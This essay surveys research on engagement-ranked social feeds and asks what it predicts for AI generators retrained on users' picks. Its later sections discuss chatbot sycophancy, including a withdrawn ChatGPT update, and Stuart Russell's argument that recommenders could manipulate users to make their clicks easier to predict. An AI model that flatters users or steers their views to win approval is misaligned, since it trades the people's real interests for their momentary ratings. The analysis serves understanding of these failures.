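Other researchers have kept the platform's ranking and changed one thing about the feed. In the summer of 2022, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, McCrosky, Stalinski and a fourth economist had 742 people install a browser extension for Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For six weeks, some participants' extensions hid posts and comments that, by a software estimate, at least 20% of people would consider rude, disrespectful or unreasonable.

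Hiding toxic posts lowered an index of engagement by 0.054 standard deviations, one of the researchers reports in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. On Facebook, people spent about 9% less time each day and clicked on fewer advertisements. They spent some of the time saved on other platforms, such as Reddit. People whose feeds hid toxic posts also wrote posts that were less toxic. A company that removed such content would lose some business to competitors, even if its users were glad it was gone.

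To find out whether people enjoyed the toxic posts they engaged with, the researchers ran a survey experiment with 4,120 people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to click through to the comments. The researchers then asked how much people would want to be paid for a future task that involved reading similar posts. If people had clicked because they enjoyed the posts, they should have asked for less. The results were mixed, but for some toxic posts people asked for more, which suggests that they had clicked out of curiosity rather than enjoyment.

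The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes a later experiment on X in which software moved hostile political posts up or down the feed. People with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts, while those who saw more hostility reported more anger and sadness.

Hostile content does not always help a platform's business, though. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest of these experiments, changed what 9,386 people saw on Facebook, Reddit and X on their computers for up to six months around the 2024 election. It compared the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and another did the same but also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added reliable news, posts that defied political stereotypes,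 or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

On average, the alternative rankings reduced daily use by 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by 19 seconds on X. X's own ranking was therefore not the best possible one for holding attention, since outsiders improved on it while pursuing another goal. Affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and wellbeing did not change.

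Users had a slightly worse experience with the new feeds, scoring 0.038 SD lower on an index of good and bad experiences. Most of the decline came from the feeds that added news and stereotype-defying posts, possibly because these displaced posts people cared about. The feed that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarization by 0.042 SD without a significant decline in users' experience. Academics had chosen all five feeds for their likely benefit to society, but feeds designed that way can fail their users, as feeds designed for clicks can.

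William Brady and colleagues had more control, because Bluesky, a network similar to X, lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 election, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The first ranked posts by predicted engagement, and the second showed them in chronological order. The third, which the researchers call "diversified extremity", reduced the reach of the few people who post the most and tend to be the most extreme.

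The engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) gives 57.3% for political posts alone after the election. People on the engagement feed overestimated how much their network disliked the other side. After the election, people on the diversified feed enjoyed Bluesky more than those on the engagement feed did.

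The two sources describe the diversified feed differently. Kellogg Insight reports that it only reduced the prominence of the most prolific accounts, regardless of content, whereas the university's release describes it as also making toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. If Kellogg Insight is right, the hostility in the engagement feed came largely from a few prolific people.

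Hardly any participants engaged with toxic posts themselves, and the engagement feed did not change how much they posted, liked or shared. A ranking that uses everyone's engagement can therefore fill a person's feed with posts that other people reacted to. Economists' usual argument for learning from choices, that people know what is good for them, does not apply here, because other people made the choices.

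### Where engagement ranking serves users

Engagement ranking works best when people engage with things because they want to see more of them, as they usually do when they like or repost. Users in Milli and colleagues' study preferred the ranked tweets overall, and much of what X's ranking adds is entertainment. Chronological feeds also have drawbacks. Meta's, for example, showed people more untrustworthy content than its ranked feed did.

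Engagement-based ranking matches people's stated preferences less well when they engage for reasons such as objecting to a post or finding out what an argument is about. Political posts attract a lot of this engagement, and the evidence for a gap between what people choose and what they say they want is strongest for these posts. A company could narrow the gap while still using engagement data by changing which actions it counts and which users it counts them from.

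Neither of the two large experiments that measured wellbeing found a change. Someone can therefore dislike many of the posts in a feed without being measurably less happy because of them. But these experiments changed the feeds of only a few thousand people, so people kept writing posts for the usual ranking. If a platform stopped rewarding outrage in everyone's feed, people might post less of it, and the effects could be larger than any experiment of this kind can show.

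This research is also mostly about politics and text, so it provides little evidence about the short recommended videos that Cho and colleagues' participants found hard to stop watching. A video feed learns largely from how long people watch, and watching takes less deliberation than replying. None of these experiments changed how a short-video feed ranks its videos and then asked people whether they regretted watching.

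## What platforms found when they changed what they optimize

Platforms have changed the feeds of all their users, whereas outside researchers can change those of only a few thousand volunteers. The people who write posts and make videos have adapted to the platforms' changes. Companies have published some of the results, and leaked documents reveal others. Both sources are selective, since companies prefer to publish experiments that worked and employees tend to leak the memos that worried them.

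### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to surveys

In YouTube's 2021 history of its recommendations, the engineer Cristos Goodrow explains why the company stopped relying on clicks. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on a video advertised as highlights and find only a fan talking about the match. Each failed attempt still counts as a click, so a viewer who has to open five videos to find the highlights produces five times as many clicks as one who finds them immediately.

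Some uploaders exploited this, including the "Reply Girls". In an interview with WNYC Studios about them, Goodrow compared the old method to a shop assistant who recommends whichever camera most people buy. He said it would be better to hear from customers how much they liked the camera after buying it.

In 2012 YouTube began giving more weight to time watched. In *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos*, it told creators that a video could last a minute or an hour, as long as people didn't click away. Views immediately fell by 20%. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) report in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* that retention rose in the longer run.

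Watch time is also flawed, because it includes time that people could have spent better. Goodrow's example is late nights he spent on random videos when he could have been learning a language. YouTube therefore asks viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only the time they spend on videos they rate four or five as "valued watchtime". Someone who watches a 40-minute video they rate two stars and a 10-minute video they rate five has 50 minutes of watch time but only 10 minutes of valued watchtime. YouTube uses a model to predict ratings for the videos that viewers don't rate.

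YouTube sometimes overrides viewers' satisfaction ratings too. A viewer may give five stars to a video claiming that the Earth is flat, much as Bob comes to enjoy conspiracy theories in Carroll and colleagues' example. YouTube has trained models on human evaluators' judgements to find such "borderline" videos, and began demoting them in 2019. Americans then spent 70% less time watching borderline videos that YouTube had recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

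### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, announced that the News Feed would favour interaction with friends and family over professionally made content. He cited research suggesting that passive viewing was worse for people's wellbeing than interacting, and he expected people to spend less time on Facebook. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed at the time, described the same aim in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing* (2018).

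In the Wall Street Journal article *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) reported that internal documents revealed another motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually leave.

Facebook called the new target "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. In its internal point system, a like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a significant comment or reshare was worth 30. Multipliers then adjusted the points based on how the people involved were connected. The ranking had counted an emoji reaction five times as much as a like since 2017, according to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*.

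People spent less time on Facebook, as Zuckerberg had predicted. In tests that August, the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

But people comment on posts they hate as well as posts they love. Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn 16,000 comments, many of them criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If Facebook counted every comment as significant, at 30 likes each, they were worth 480,000 likes before any multipliers. BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on self-care and animals.

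Political parties adapted as well. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50% to 80%. Parties have reason to blame an algorithm for their own negative posts, but Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints in Spain, Taiwan and India.

This adaptation may explain why Facebook's measurements conflict. In repeated surveys in the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. But in an experiment that year, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction was 0.5% higher with the new ranking than with the old one. If publishers wrote angrier posts to suit the new ranking, users still on the old ranking would have seen some of those posts too. Both groups' feeds would then have got worse, and the experiment would have missed part of the harm.

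YouTube and Facebook both began to reward actions that take more effort, such as watching for ten minutes rather than clicking, or commenting rather than liking. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that such actions are generally more valuable for retention. But people also make the effort to comment when they object to a post.

### Adding quality scores and surveys

Cunningham and colleagues drew on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, who represented seven large platforms, three universities and the Integrity Institute. Several platforms reported experiments in which users on chronological feeds spent substantially less time and came back less often, with the difference lasting for months or years. Published and leaked figures also favour ranking:

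| Experiment with a fully or partly chronological feed | Result |
|---|---|
| Facebook, 2018 | 3% less time after 10 days, and still falling |
| Facebook, 2020 | 20% less time over three months |
| Instagram, 2020 | 10% less time over three months |
| Twitter, from 2016 | About 38% fewer posts seen per day |

These figures measure time spent and posts seen, not retention, and the evidence on retention comes mainly from the companies' unpublished experiments. The ranked feeds also used many signals besides predicted engagement, and those signals account for some of the results.

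Quality scores are one such signal. They rate an item, for example as clickbait or spam, regardless of who is viewing it. Using them can lower engagement at first and raise it later. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook instead removed some quality scores from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

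Platforms typically test a change for a week or two before deciding whether to launch it. A test that short would have suggested that clickbait was good for Facebook.

The workshop also discussed surveys about individual posts, which five of the seven platforms already used in models that predict people's answers. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by whether users would call them "worth your time" cut views of misinformation by 12%. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this correlation.

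People can also state preferences through settings, such as muting a topic. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes these stated preferences, where they exist, as the best evidence of what users value in the long term. But on most platforms only a few percent of people use any such control other than following accounts, and the default strongly affects what they choose. Meta found that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the option on, while 35% kept them hidden when the option was on by default.

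### From a few answers to a prediction for everyone

Most people who watch a video never answer a question about it. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how thousands of answers a day can influence a feed of short videos:

1. Facebook selects viewing sessions at random and asks how well the video the person has just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5.
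2. Analysts weight the answers to correct for the fact that some kinds of people respond less often than others.
3. They reduce each answer to a yes or a no and train a small model to predict it. Its inputs include predictions the main ranking model already makes, such as how likely the person is to like or share the video.
4. The small model estimates the answer for any user and any video, and the ranking formula includes that estimate.

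The company can use the answers to interpret its engagement data. If people often comment on a certain kind of video but rarely say it matches their interests, the small model can learn to give those comments less weight.

When Meta used its older rules to identify videos that matched people's interests, people agreed with the result 48.3% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the new model. In an experiment with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The model had learned to predict answers to this kind of survey question, so the improved ratings confirm that the method works but don't show whether people were glad of the time they spent.

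Predictions of this kind are often rough. One platform told the workshop that such predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's answers, which means they account for only about 4% of the variation in those answers. They can still be useful when a platform has many candidates to choose from. If it shows only the 10% of its videos with the highest predictions, and both predictions and answers follow a bell curve, the average answer will be 0.35 standard deviations higher than for videos chosen at random.

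*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) treats questionnaire answers as a direct measure of users' true satisfaction. Platform staff at the workshop had found the answers less reliable. People respond differently to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?", and on five-point scales they almost always choose 4 or 5. YouTube once tried to spread the answers out with a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

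### Asking people whether they will come back

Researchers at Meta have since published some of the evidence on retention that was missing in 2024. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked some users how likely they were to come back to the platform for posts similar to the one they had just seen, and asked others whether a video had been worth their time or matched their interests. Each question received about 59,000 to 76,000 answers, from 18 countries.

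They then tested whether each answer helped predict if the person would return to watch videos the next day. The last column covers people with little recorded activity.

| Information used | Correct predictions, all users | Correct predictions, users with little history |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Plus "likely to return" | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Plus "worth your time" | 78.0% | 73.2% |
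| Plus "matches my interests" | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Whether someone thought a video was worth their time did not help predict whether they would return. This cannot be just because one video is a small part of a day, since the question about returning also concerned one video.

The question that worked asks people to predict their own behaviour. Someone who opens the app every night, and wishes they didn't, could truthfully answer "very likely". The answer is a stated intention, but it may not reflect what the person considers good for them.

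To use the question in ranking, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to estimate *p*, the probability that a user would call a return likely or very likely. They then adjusted each video's existing score:

if *p* > 0.76: new score = old score + α

if *p* < 0.38: new score = old score − β × (0.38 − *p*)

Scores in between stay the same. Engineers choose α and β. With invented values of 0.02 for α and 0.1 for β, a video's score of 0.100 rises to 0.120 if *p* is 0.80 and falls to 0.090 if *p* is 0.28.

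In a 14-day experiment, the change increased sessions per user by 0.03%. Reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%. Bakhshi and colleagues say the experiment was too short to show whether users benefit in the longer run.

MediaPost reports that Pinterest, where people save images and ideas, also uses answers to in-app surveys, along with independent assessments of quality. Two of its staff wrote that optimizing purely for engagement can bring up clickbait or even harmful content. A later Pinterest project, *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), learns from how people revisit content instead of from surveys. It improved long-term retention in an experiment with 24 million users. Going back to something is better evidence of interest than a first click, because the person already knows what they will find, though people also revisit things out of habit.

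### The defence of engagement ranking

In September 2026, Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, defended ranking at a press briefing in Australia, where the government plans to make platforms prompt users to turn it off. According to The Next Web's *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, he said that when people switch to a chronological feed on Instagram, engagement can fall by as much as 50% and satisfaction drops sharply. He explained that companies, brands and publishers post so much that they take over a chronological feed.

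The fall in engagement is much larger than the 10% fall in time spent on Instagram in the 2020 experiment, but the two measure different things, and "as much as" refers to the largest fall. Critics of engagement ranking would also hope for a fall in engagement, so it can't establish whether people are worse off.

The drop in satisfaction is the stronger part of the argument because it concerns what users say about their experience. Such a drop would be unusual, since Cunningham and colleagues report that most ranking changes affect satisfaction too little to detect reliably. The account of the briefing gives no figure for satisfaction and doesn't mention wellbeing or regret.

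The Next Web objects that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, so turning off the ranking for one person does not remove those posts. A feed limited to friends might do better. *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app* (The Next Web, 2026) notes that Instagram users were still asking in June for a chronological feed of people they follow.

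*Australia’s proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that Mosseri was still opposing parts of the Australian rules in October. If the rules take effect, they will test his claim, because users who find the chronological feed much worse should soon turn the ranking back on.

A chronological feed is also a weak baseline, so beating it does not show that ranking by engagement is better than ranking by something else. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues, 2026) compares several alternatives to Netflix's current recommendations, using a model of what two million American users chose from about 7,000 titles. It estimates that engagement would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular ones to everyone, and by 4% if it used the type of algorithm it had ten years earlier. The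 older type of algorithm would therefore keep three-quarters of the current system's gain over random recommendations.

In the model, a Netflix recommendation also triples the probability that an average user will watch a title. But choosing the right people to show a title to contributed about six times as much to the effect of recommendations as showing it to more people.

Zielnicki and colleagues used engagement to measure the value of recommendations to Netflix, and declined to make precise claims about their value to users. They expect higher retention to reflect greater consumer welfare, but note that recommendations could raise engagement in ways that affect viewers differently. For example, a recommendation may save someone a long search or tempt them into another episode. Netflix subscribers pay to stay, so retention is better evidence of value there than on a free app.

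### Whether coming back is evidence of welfare

Retention is a better guide than clicks. At Facebook, retention eventually showed the harm from clickbait, which a month of engagement data had not shown. The two-systems model also supports using retention, because in that model the reflective self decides whether to come back.

But the experiment in *Digital Addiction* suggests that habit can produce return visits too. Many of the students who used TikTok would have paid for everyone to leave it.

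Facebook's 2018 change is a more direct test because the company measured both retention and wellbeing. The number of daily users mostly rose, but a survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general wellbeing between users with the new ranking and a group that had kept the old one for six months. If the two groups were equal in size, the margin of error was only about 0.012 standard deviations, but comparison groups are often much smaller, which would make it larger. The gain in daily users may also have been too small to affect wellbeing noticeably. Retention and wellbeing may still be related, but a company cannot treat a rise in one as proof of a rise in the other.

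A company could separate habit from value by pausing the app for a few weeks for a random group of willing users, then asking whether they wanted it back. Those who had been using it mainly out of habit should be less keen to return. Ordinary ranking experiments do not interrupt people's daily use, so they cannot separate the two.

### Poor signals and business interests

A feed can serve people badly because the company has misjudged what users value. This happens in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, where the company wants only to make users happy. A company can also know that a ranking serves people badly and keep it because engagement brings in advertising revenue. Better data would correct the misjudgement but would not remove the reason to keep a profitable ranking.

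YouTube's problem in 2011 was mostly that clicks were a poor signal of what people wanted to watch. The company accepted a 20% fall in views to correct this. Doing so was also in its business interest, since viewers who cannot find what they are looking for may give up on the site.

Facebook's response to the side effects of MSI is better evidence of a conflict of interest. Its data scientists traced part of the problem to a term in the formula that promoted posts likely to attract comments and shares as they passed down long chains of strangers. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health posts limited the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Anna Stepanov, who led the work, then proposed extending it to other posts. Zuckerberg was open to a test, but by her account he said the company would not launch the change if there was "a material tradeoff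 with MSI impact".

By then Facebook knew about the problem and had a partial remedy. Hagey and Horwitz report that Zuckerberg resisted some fixes because he worried people would engage less, though he may have sincerely believed that MSI measured something good for users, since he had introduced it for that reason. In 2021 the company began giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the downsides of relying on engagement for such topics outweighed the benefits.

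Business interests can also work against engagement. Cunningham observes that nudity, bad language and partisan posts often keep people coming back, and that platforms have been disappointed to find that users say they feel fairly positive about such content. Platforms still want less of it, partly because advertisers, app stores and regulators object. In this case clicks, retention and stated preferences largely agree, and the company overrides all of them.

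Surveys do not remove the conflict of interest, because the company chooses the questions. Bakhshi and colleagues preferred their question to "worth your time" because it predicted return visits better. That is a sensible way to find a signal of retention, but a company that chooses all its questions this way will tend to discard the ones that could show that people keep returning to something they do not think is worth their time.

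## What feeds predict for a generator trained on human picks

A ranked feed and a generator trained on picks both learn from people's choices and then shape what people choose from next. On feeds, this process has favoured whatever people click on, watch or argue with, which sometimes differs from what they say they want. Generators should develop the same fault if learning from choices causes it, but they may not if the cause is peculiar to social media, such as advertising or an audience of strangers.

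### A worked example of retraining

Suppose a coding assistant writes two types of proposal. In the programmer's considered view a month later, type A is worth 10 and type B is worth 6. Type B looks simpler at first glance, so programmers accept 45% of type B proposals and only 30% of type A. The assistant starts by writing equal numbers of each. After every round, the company retrains it on the accepted proposals, so the next round's output has the same mix as those proposals.

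Of the first 100 proposals, 50 are type A and 50 are type B. Programmers accept 15 of type A and, on average, 22.5 of type B, so type B makes up 22.5/37.5 = 60% of the training data and 60% of the next round's output. Each round multiplies the ratio of B to A by 0.45/0.30 = 1.5. After five rounds:

ratio of B to A = 1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6

share of B = 7.6 / (7.6 + 1) ≈ 88%

acceptance rate = 0.12 × 30% + 0.88 × 45% ≈ 43%

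average worth = 0.12 × 10 + 0.88 × 6 ≈ 6.5

| Rounds of retraining | Share of type B | Acceptance rate | Average worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37.5% | 8.0 |
| 1 | 60% | 39.0% | 7.6 |
| 2 | 69% | 40.4% | 7.2 |
| 3 | 77% | 41.6% | 6.9 |
| 4 | 84% | 42.5% | 6.7 |
| 5 | 88% | 43.3% | 6.5 |

The programmer's loss also depends on the effort of reading and rejecting proposals. The average worth of an accepted proposal falls from 7.6 to 6.3, but the programmer finds one after about 2.3 attempts instead of 2.7. If reading each proposal took effort worth more than about 3.6 units, the change would be an improvement overall.

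Now suppose that programmers accept type A 45% of the time and type B 30%. Type A then grows to 88% of output, and average worth rises from 8 to 9.5. The acceptance rate goes through the same values as in the table, so the company cannot tell from that rate whether its assistant is getting better or worse.

The example is a simple case of a general result. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) study models that developers retrain on outputs that users picked. For instance, the image generator Midjourney offers four pictures for each request, and the public dataset JourneyDB collects the ones that users chose to enlarge. Ferbach and colleagues prove that if developers train only on such picks, the model's output loses its variety and converges on whatever people are most likely to pick. This can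 happen faster when the options differ more in how likely people are to pick them.

They also show that when users choose among very many options, *t* rounds of retraining have the same effect as RLHF with a penalty of 1/*t* for departing from the original model. The example follows the same formula, so its five rounds correspond to a penalty of one-fifth. The drift is slower with fewer options. If programmers always chose between two proposals and still favoured B over A by 1.5 to 1, type B would reach 74% after five rounds.

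### Five predictions

The example and the record of feeds suggest five predictions about generators trained on picks.

1. The generator will learn whatever makes people pick a proposal, including features that have nothing to do with its worth. Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as a sign that the article was valuable. As Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, puts it, clickbait "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". A more accurate model of clicks doesn't remove that difference. In its summary of the research on X's feed, Stanford HAI reports that the better the algorithm gets at reading behaviour, the further it drifts from what users care about. In a chatbot, a confident tone, a tidy layout or agreement with the user could play the part of the headline.

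2. The gap between picks and worth will be widest where people pick quickly and the consequences arrive late or stay hidden. The two Facebook systems that Agan and colleagues compared fit this pattern. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, observe that search engines and online shops, where users express their intent more clearly, have fewer such problems than endless feeds and autoplay. A generator should therefore learn more reliably from picks of spreadsheet formulas, where a wrong total is easy to spot, than from picks of pension advice.

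3. Tests that use the same picks as their measure will miss the loss. If the company in the example ran an A/B test of the fifth-round assistant against the original, it would find acceptance up by 5.8 percentage points and launch the new version. A longer test of acceptance would give the same answer. To detect the fall in worth, the company would need a measure that doesn't come from the pick, such as how much of the accepted code programmers have had to rewrite a month later.

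4. The harm will fall mostly on a susceptible minority. Self-control problems were similarly uneven in *Digital Addiction*. Suppose that a reassuring answer about a symptom is worth 1 more than a frank answer to 95 users in 100, and 40 less to the other five, who put off seeing a doctor. If everybody prefers the reassuring answer when they read it, the company records unanimous approval of a change that costs users 1.05 each on average. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew, predicts that A/B tests and thumbs-up ratings will go wrong wherever the best outcome for the typical user differs from the best outcome on average.

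5. Picks will still be better than no feedback, and better signals will narrow the gap. Add a worthless type C that programmers accept 5% of the time, and let the assistant start with a third of each type. Average worth rises from 5.3 to 7.2 in two rounds as type C disappears, then falls to 6.5 by the fifth as type B displaces type A. The company would do best to stop after two rounds, though the acceptance rate keeps rising. It could also use later ratings, as YouTube does with valued watchtime. If, in the original two-type example, it weights each accepted proposal by its true worth, type A contributes 0.30 × 10 = 3 for every 2.7 from type B. Type A then reaches 63% after five rounds, and average worth rises to 8.5.

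Predictions 1 and 3 follow almost by arithmetic once people's picks depend on something other than worth. How often that happens and how large the loss is remain uncertain. Predictions 2 and 4 depend more on human behaviour. Prediction 4 has the weakest precedent, since most studies of feeds were too small to measure effects on a few vulnerable people.

### Making new options

A feed can select only from what people have posted. Kleinberg and colleagues write that their party analogy begins to break down, since no host can engineer potato chips precisely to maximize how many a guest eats. They argue that a platform comes close to doing this by choosing from an enormous stock of posts. A generator can instead write the item that people are most likely to pick, for one user and one request.

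Rare outputs can therefore become common. Suppose that one proposal in 10,000 has a feature that doubles its chance of acceptance. The ratio of proposals with the feature to those without it doubles each round, so after 14 rounds more than half of all proposals have it. A feed could show a post with the feature to everyone, but it would have only as many such posts as people had written.

Authors adapt to feeds too, but more slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes American politicians learning to be less civil because uncivil posts got more attention.

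A generator can write new options, which magnifies both the good and bad effects of learning from people's choices. It can exploit errors in people's picks further than a feed could, but where picks track worth, it can also produce a working program that nobody had written before. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a generator has a larger content manifold, whose shape determines whether the additional options help.

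### Careful readers and visible results

People can read and run code before relying on it, so their picks match its value more closely. This is probably the best reason to expect coding assistants to do better than feeds.

But careful reading helps only with faults that a reader can notice. Suppose that 80% of an assistant's proposals are sound, 10% have an obvious fault, and 10% have a hidden one, such as a security hole. Programmers accept 60% of the sound proposals, 10% of those with obvious faults, and 60% of those with hidden faults, which look sound to them. After two rounds of retraining on the accepted proposals, obvious faults have fallen to 0.3% of proposals and hidden ones have risen slightly, to 11%. The assistant is much better than before, but nearly all of its remaining faults are ones that its users don't catch. If users start reading less carefully because they rarely find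 an error, the gap between what they accept and what is sound widens again.

People also can't quickly test the answers to much of what they ask chatbots. Work fell from 51.6% to 32.2% of consumer ChatGPT requests, and requests for advice overtook requests for writing, according to OpenAI figures reported in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* (Rijo, 2026). A person who asks whether to leave a job or confront a sister may not learn for years whether the answer was good, and never finds out how the alternative would have gone. The comparison with a careful programmer therefore offers these users little reassurance.

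### Subscriptions and advertising

A platform that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer, while a company that sells flat-rate subscriptions earns nothing from an extra hour and has to pay for the computing. *Claude is a space to think* says that Anthropic keeps its Claude models free of advertisements partly because they would reward the company for how long people stay and how often they return. It adds that the most useful conversation may be a short one. The argument also favours Anthropic's own business, which relies mainly on subscriptions and business contracts, but the incentive it describes is real.

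Subscriptions narrow the gap less than this suggests, because a subscriber has to want to renew. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) note in their review, *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, that subscription services must maximize retention, while current designs struggle with long-term outcomes. Partnership on AI likewise reports that engagement matters to every recommender, whatever the business model, because a system with no engagement has no users.

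Chatbots are also gaining advertisers. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced in January that the company would test ads on ChatGPT's free tier and its cheapest paid one. It promised that ads would not influence answers and that the company does not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT. An opinion piece republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026) judged the promise about time the hardest to keep. By the end of August, ad revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* counts more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries. In December, OpenAI's finance chief said the rate was $3 billion after a spike on Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*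 (2026).

The revenue gives OpenAI a growing financial interest in longer and more frequent conversations, as Facebook has in longer sessions, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has broken its promises. A person who resigned from the company makes the same comparison in DT Next's *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, and adds that people tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs. Advertising based on what people disclose could manipulate them in ways that nobody yet knows how to detect. Anthropic also thinks that this openness makes conversations easier to influence than other digital products. It is a reason to be more concerned about chatbots than about feeds.

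### Other training signals

Developers rarely train a generator on users' picks alone. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company's reward signals are based partly on whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with its published rules, and on whether users like them. A coding assistant can also learn from automatic tests of the code it writes. These other signals counteract users' picks when those picks would make the model less useful.

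Original data limits the takeover more when it makes up a larger share of the training data. In the two-type example, if half the training data in every round comes from the original, equal mix of A and B, type B settles at 59% of output instead of taking over, and average worth stays at 7.6. If only a tenth comes from the original mix, type B settles at 87% and average worth at 6.5, so a small share of original data prevents a complete takeover but not most of the loss in worth.

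Ferbach and colleagues similarly prove for the general case that a model stays within a bounded distance of the reference data if every round includes that data. But in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), adding a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator retrained on picks that an attacker had partly altered.

Feeds have restraints of this kind too, such as the quality scores that Facebook and YouTube use against clickbait. These restraints can weaken without anyone intending it. OpenAI believes this happened in 2025, when changes including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had limited sycophancy.

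### Published arguments over the comparison

In *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calls social media feeds an example of misaligned AI. He writes that their algorithms clearly understand people's short-term preferences and exploit something in the brain that overrides the long-term ones. An essay on jasmi.news puts more of the responsibility on users. It argues that sycophantic AI was inevitable because most people choose what flatters them and companies supply it. It also gives the failure to build satisfying feeds as a reason for pessimism about AI alignment in general.

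In the worked example, the outcome depends on which type people accept more often and on what else the company trains on, so "inevitable" is too strong. Not every feed has failed its users either, since Twitter's ranking did slightly better than chronological order in users' own ratings.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues treat feeds as an early case of the alignment problem and draw lessons from how companies have repaired them. Engineers first fought clickbait with simple measures, such as how long a reader stayed on a page before going back. They then had people label examples of clickbait and trained models to recognize it, which worked better. Stray and colleagues see the same steps in many repairs: someone notices a problem, engineers build a way to measure it, and the company adjusts the ranking. This approach deals only with problems that are already widespread, favours those that designers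 themselves notice, and can create new ones, as when a platform replaces clicks with time spent. A developer who trains flattery out of a chatbot after users complain is following the same steps and can't be sure of avoiding other faults.

*Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (zdgroff, 2021) quotes at length a more alarming argument from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Russell argues that an algorithm can maximize clicks by showing people what they like, but it can get more clicks by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. People with extreme political views are more predictable, so the algorithm learns to make people's views more extreme. Russell then asks readers to imagine what a really intelligent algorithm could do.

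zdgroff accepts that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave this way, but doubts that feeds already do. Changing people is hard, and any gain in predictability would be tiny compared with the gain from showing them what they already want to click on. In the same discussion, another participant offers a simpler explanation: people click on extreme content, so the algorithm shows it to them, and some of them become more extreme as a side effect. Others reply that the algorithm's purpose is beside the point if the result is the same, and that Facebook had at least experimented with reinforcement learning for its notifications, a method that can take later effects into account.

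The evidence since then doesn't settle the matter in Russell's favour. The study by Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues used simulated users in a setting built to reward manipulation, though CITRIS, a University of California research institute, announced it as revealing that certain recommenders try to manipulate their users.

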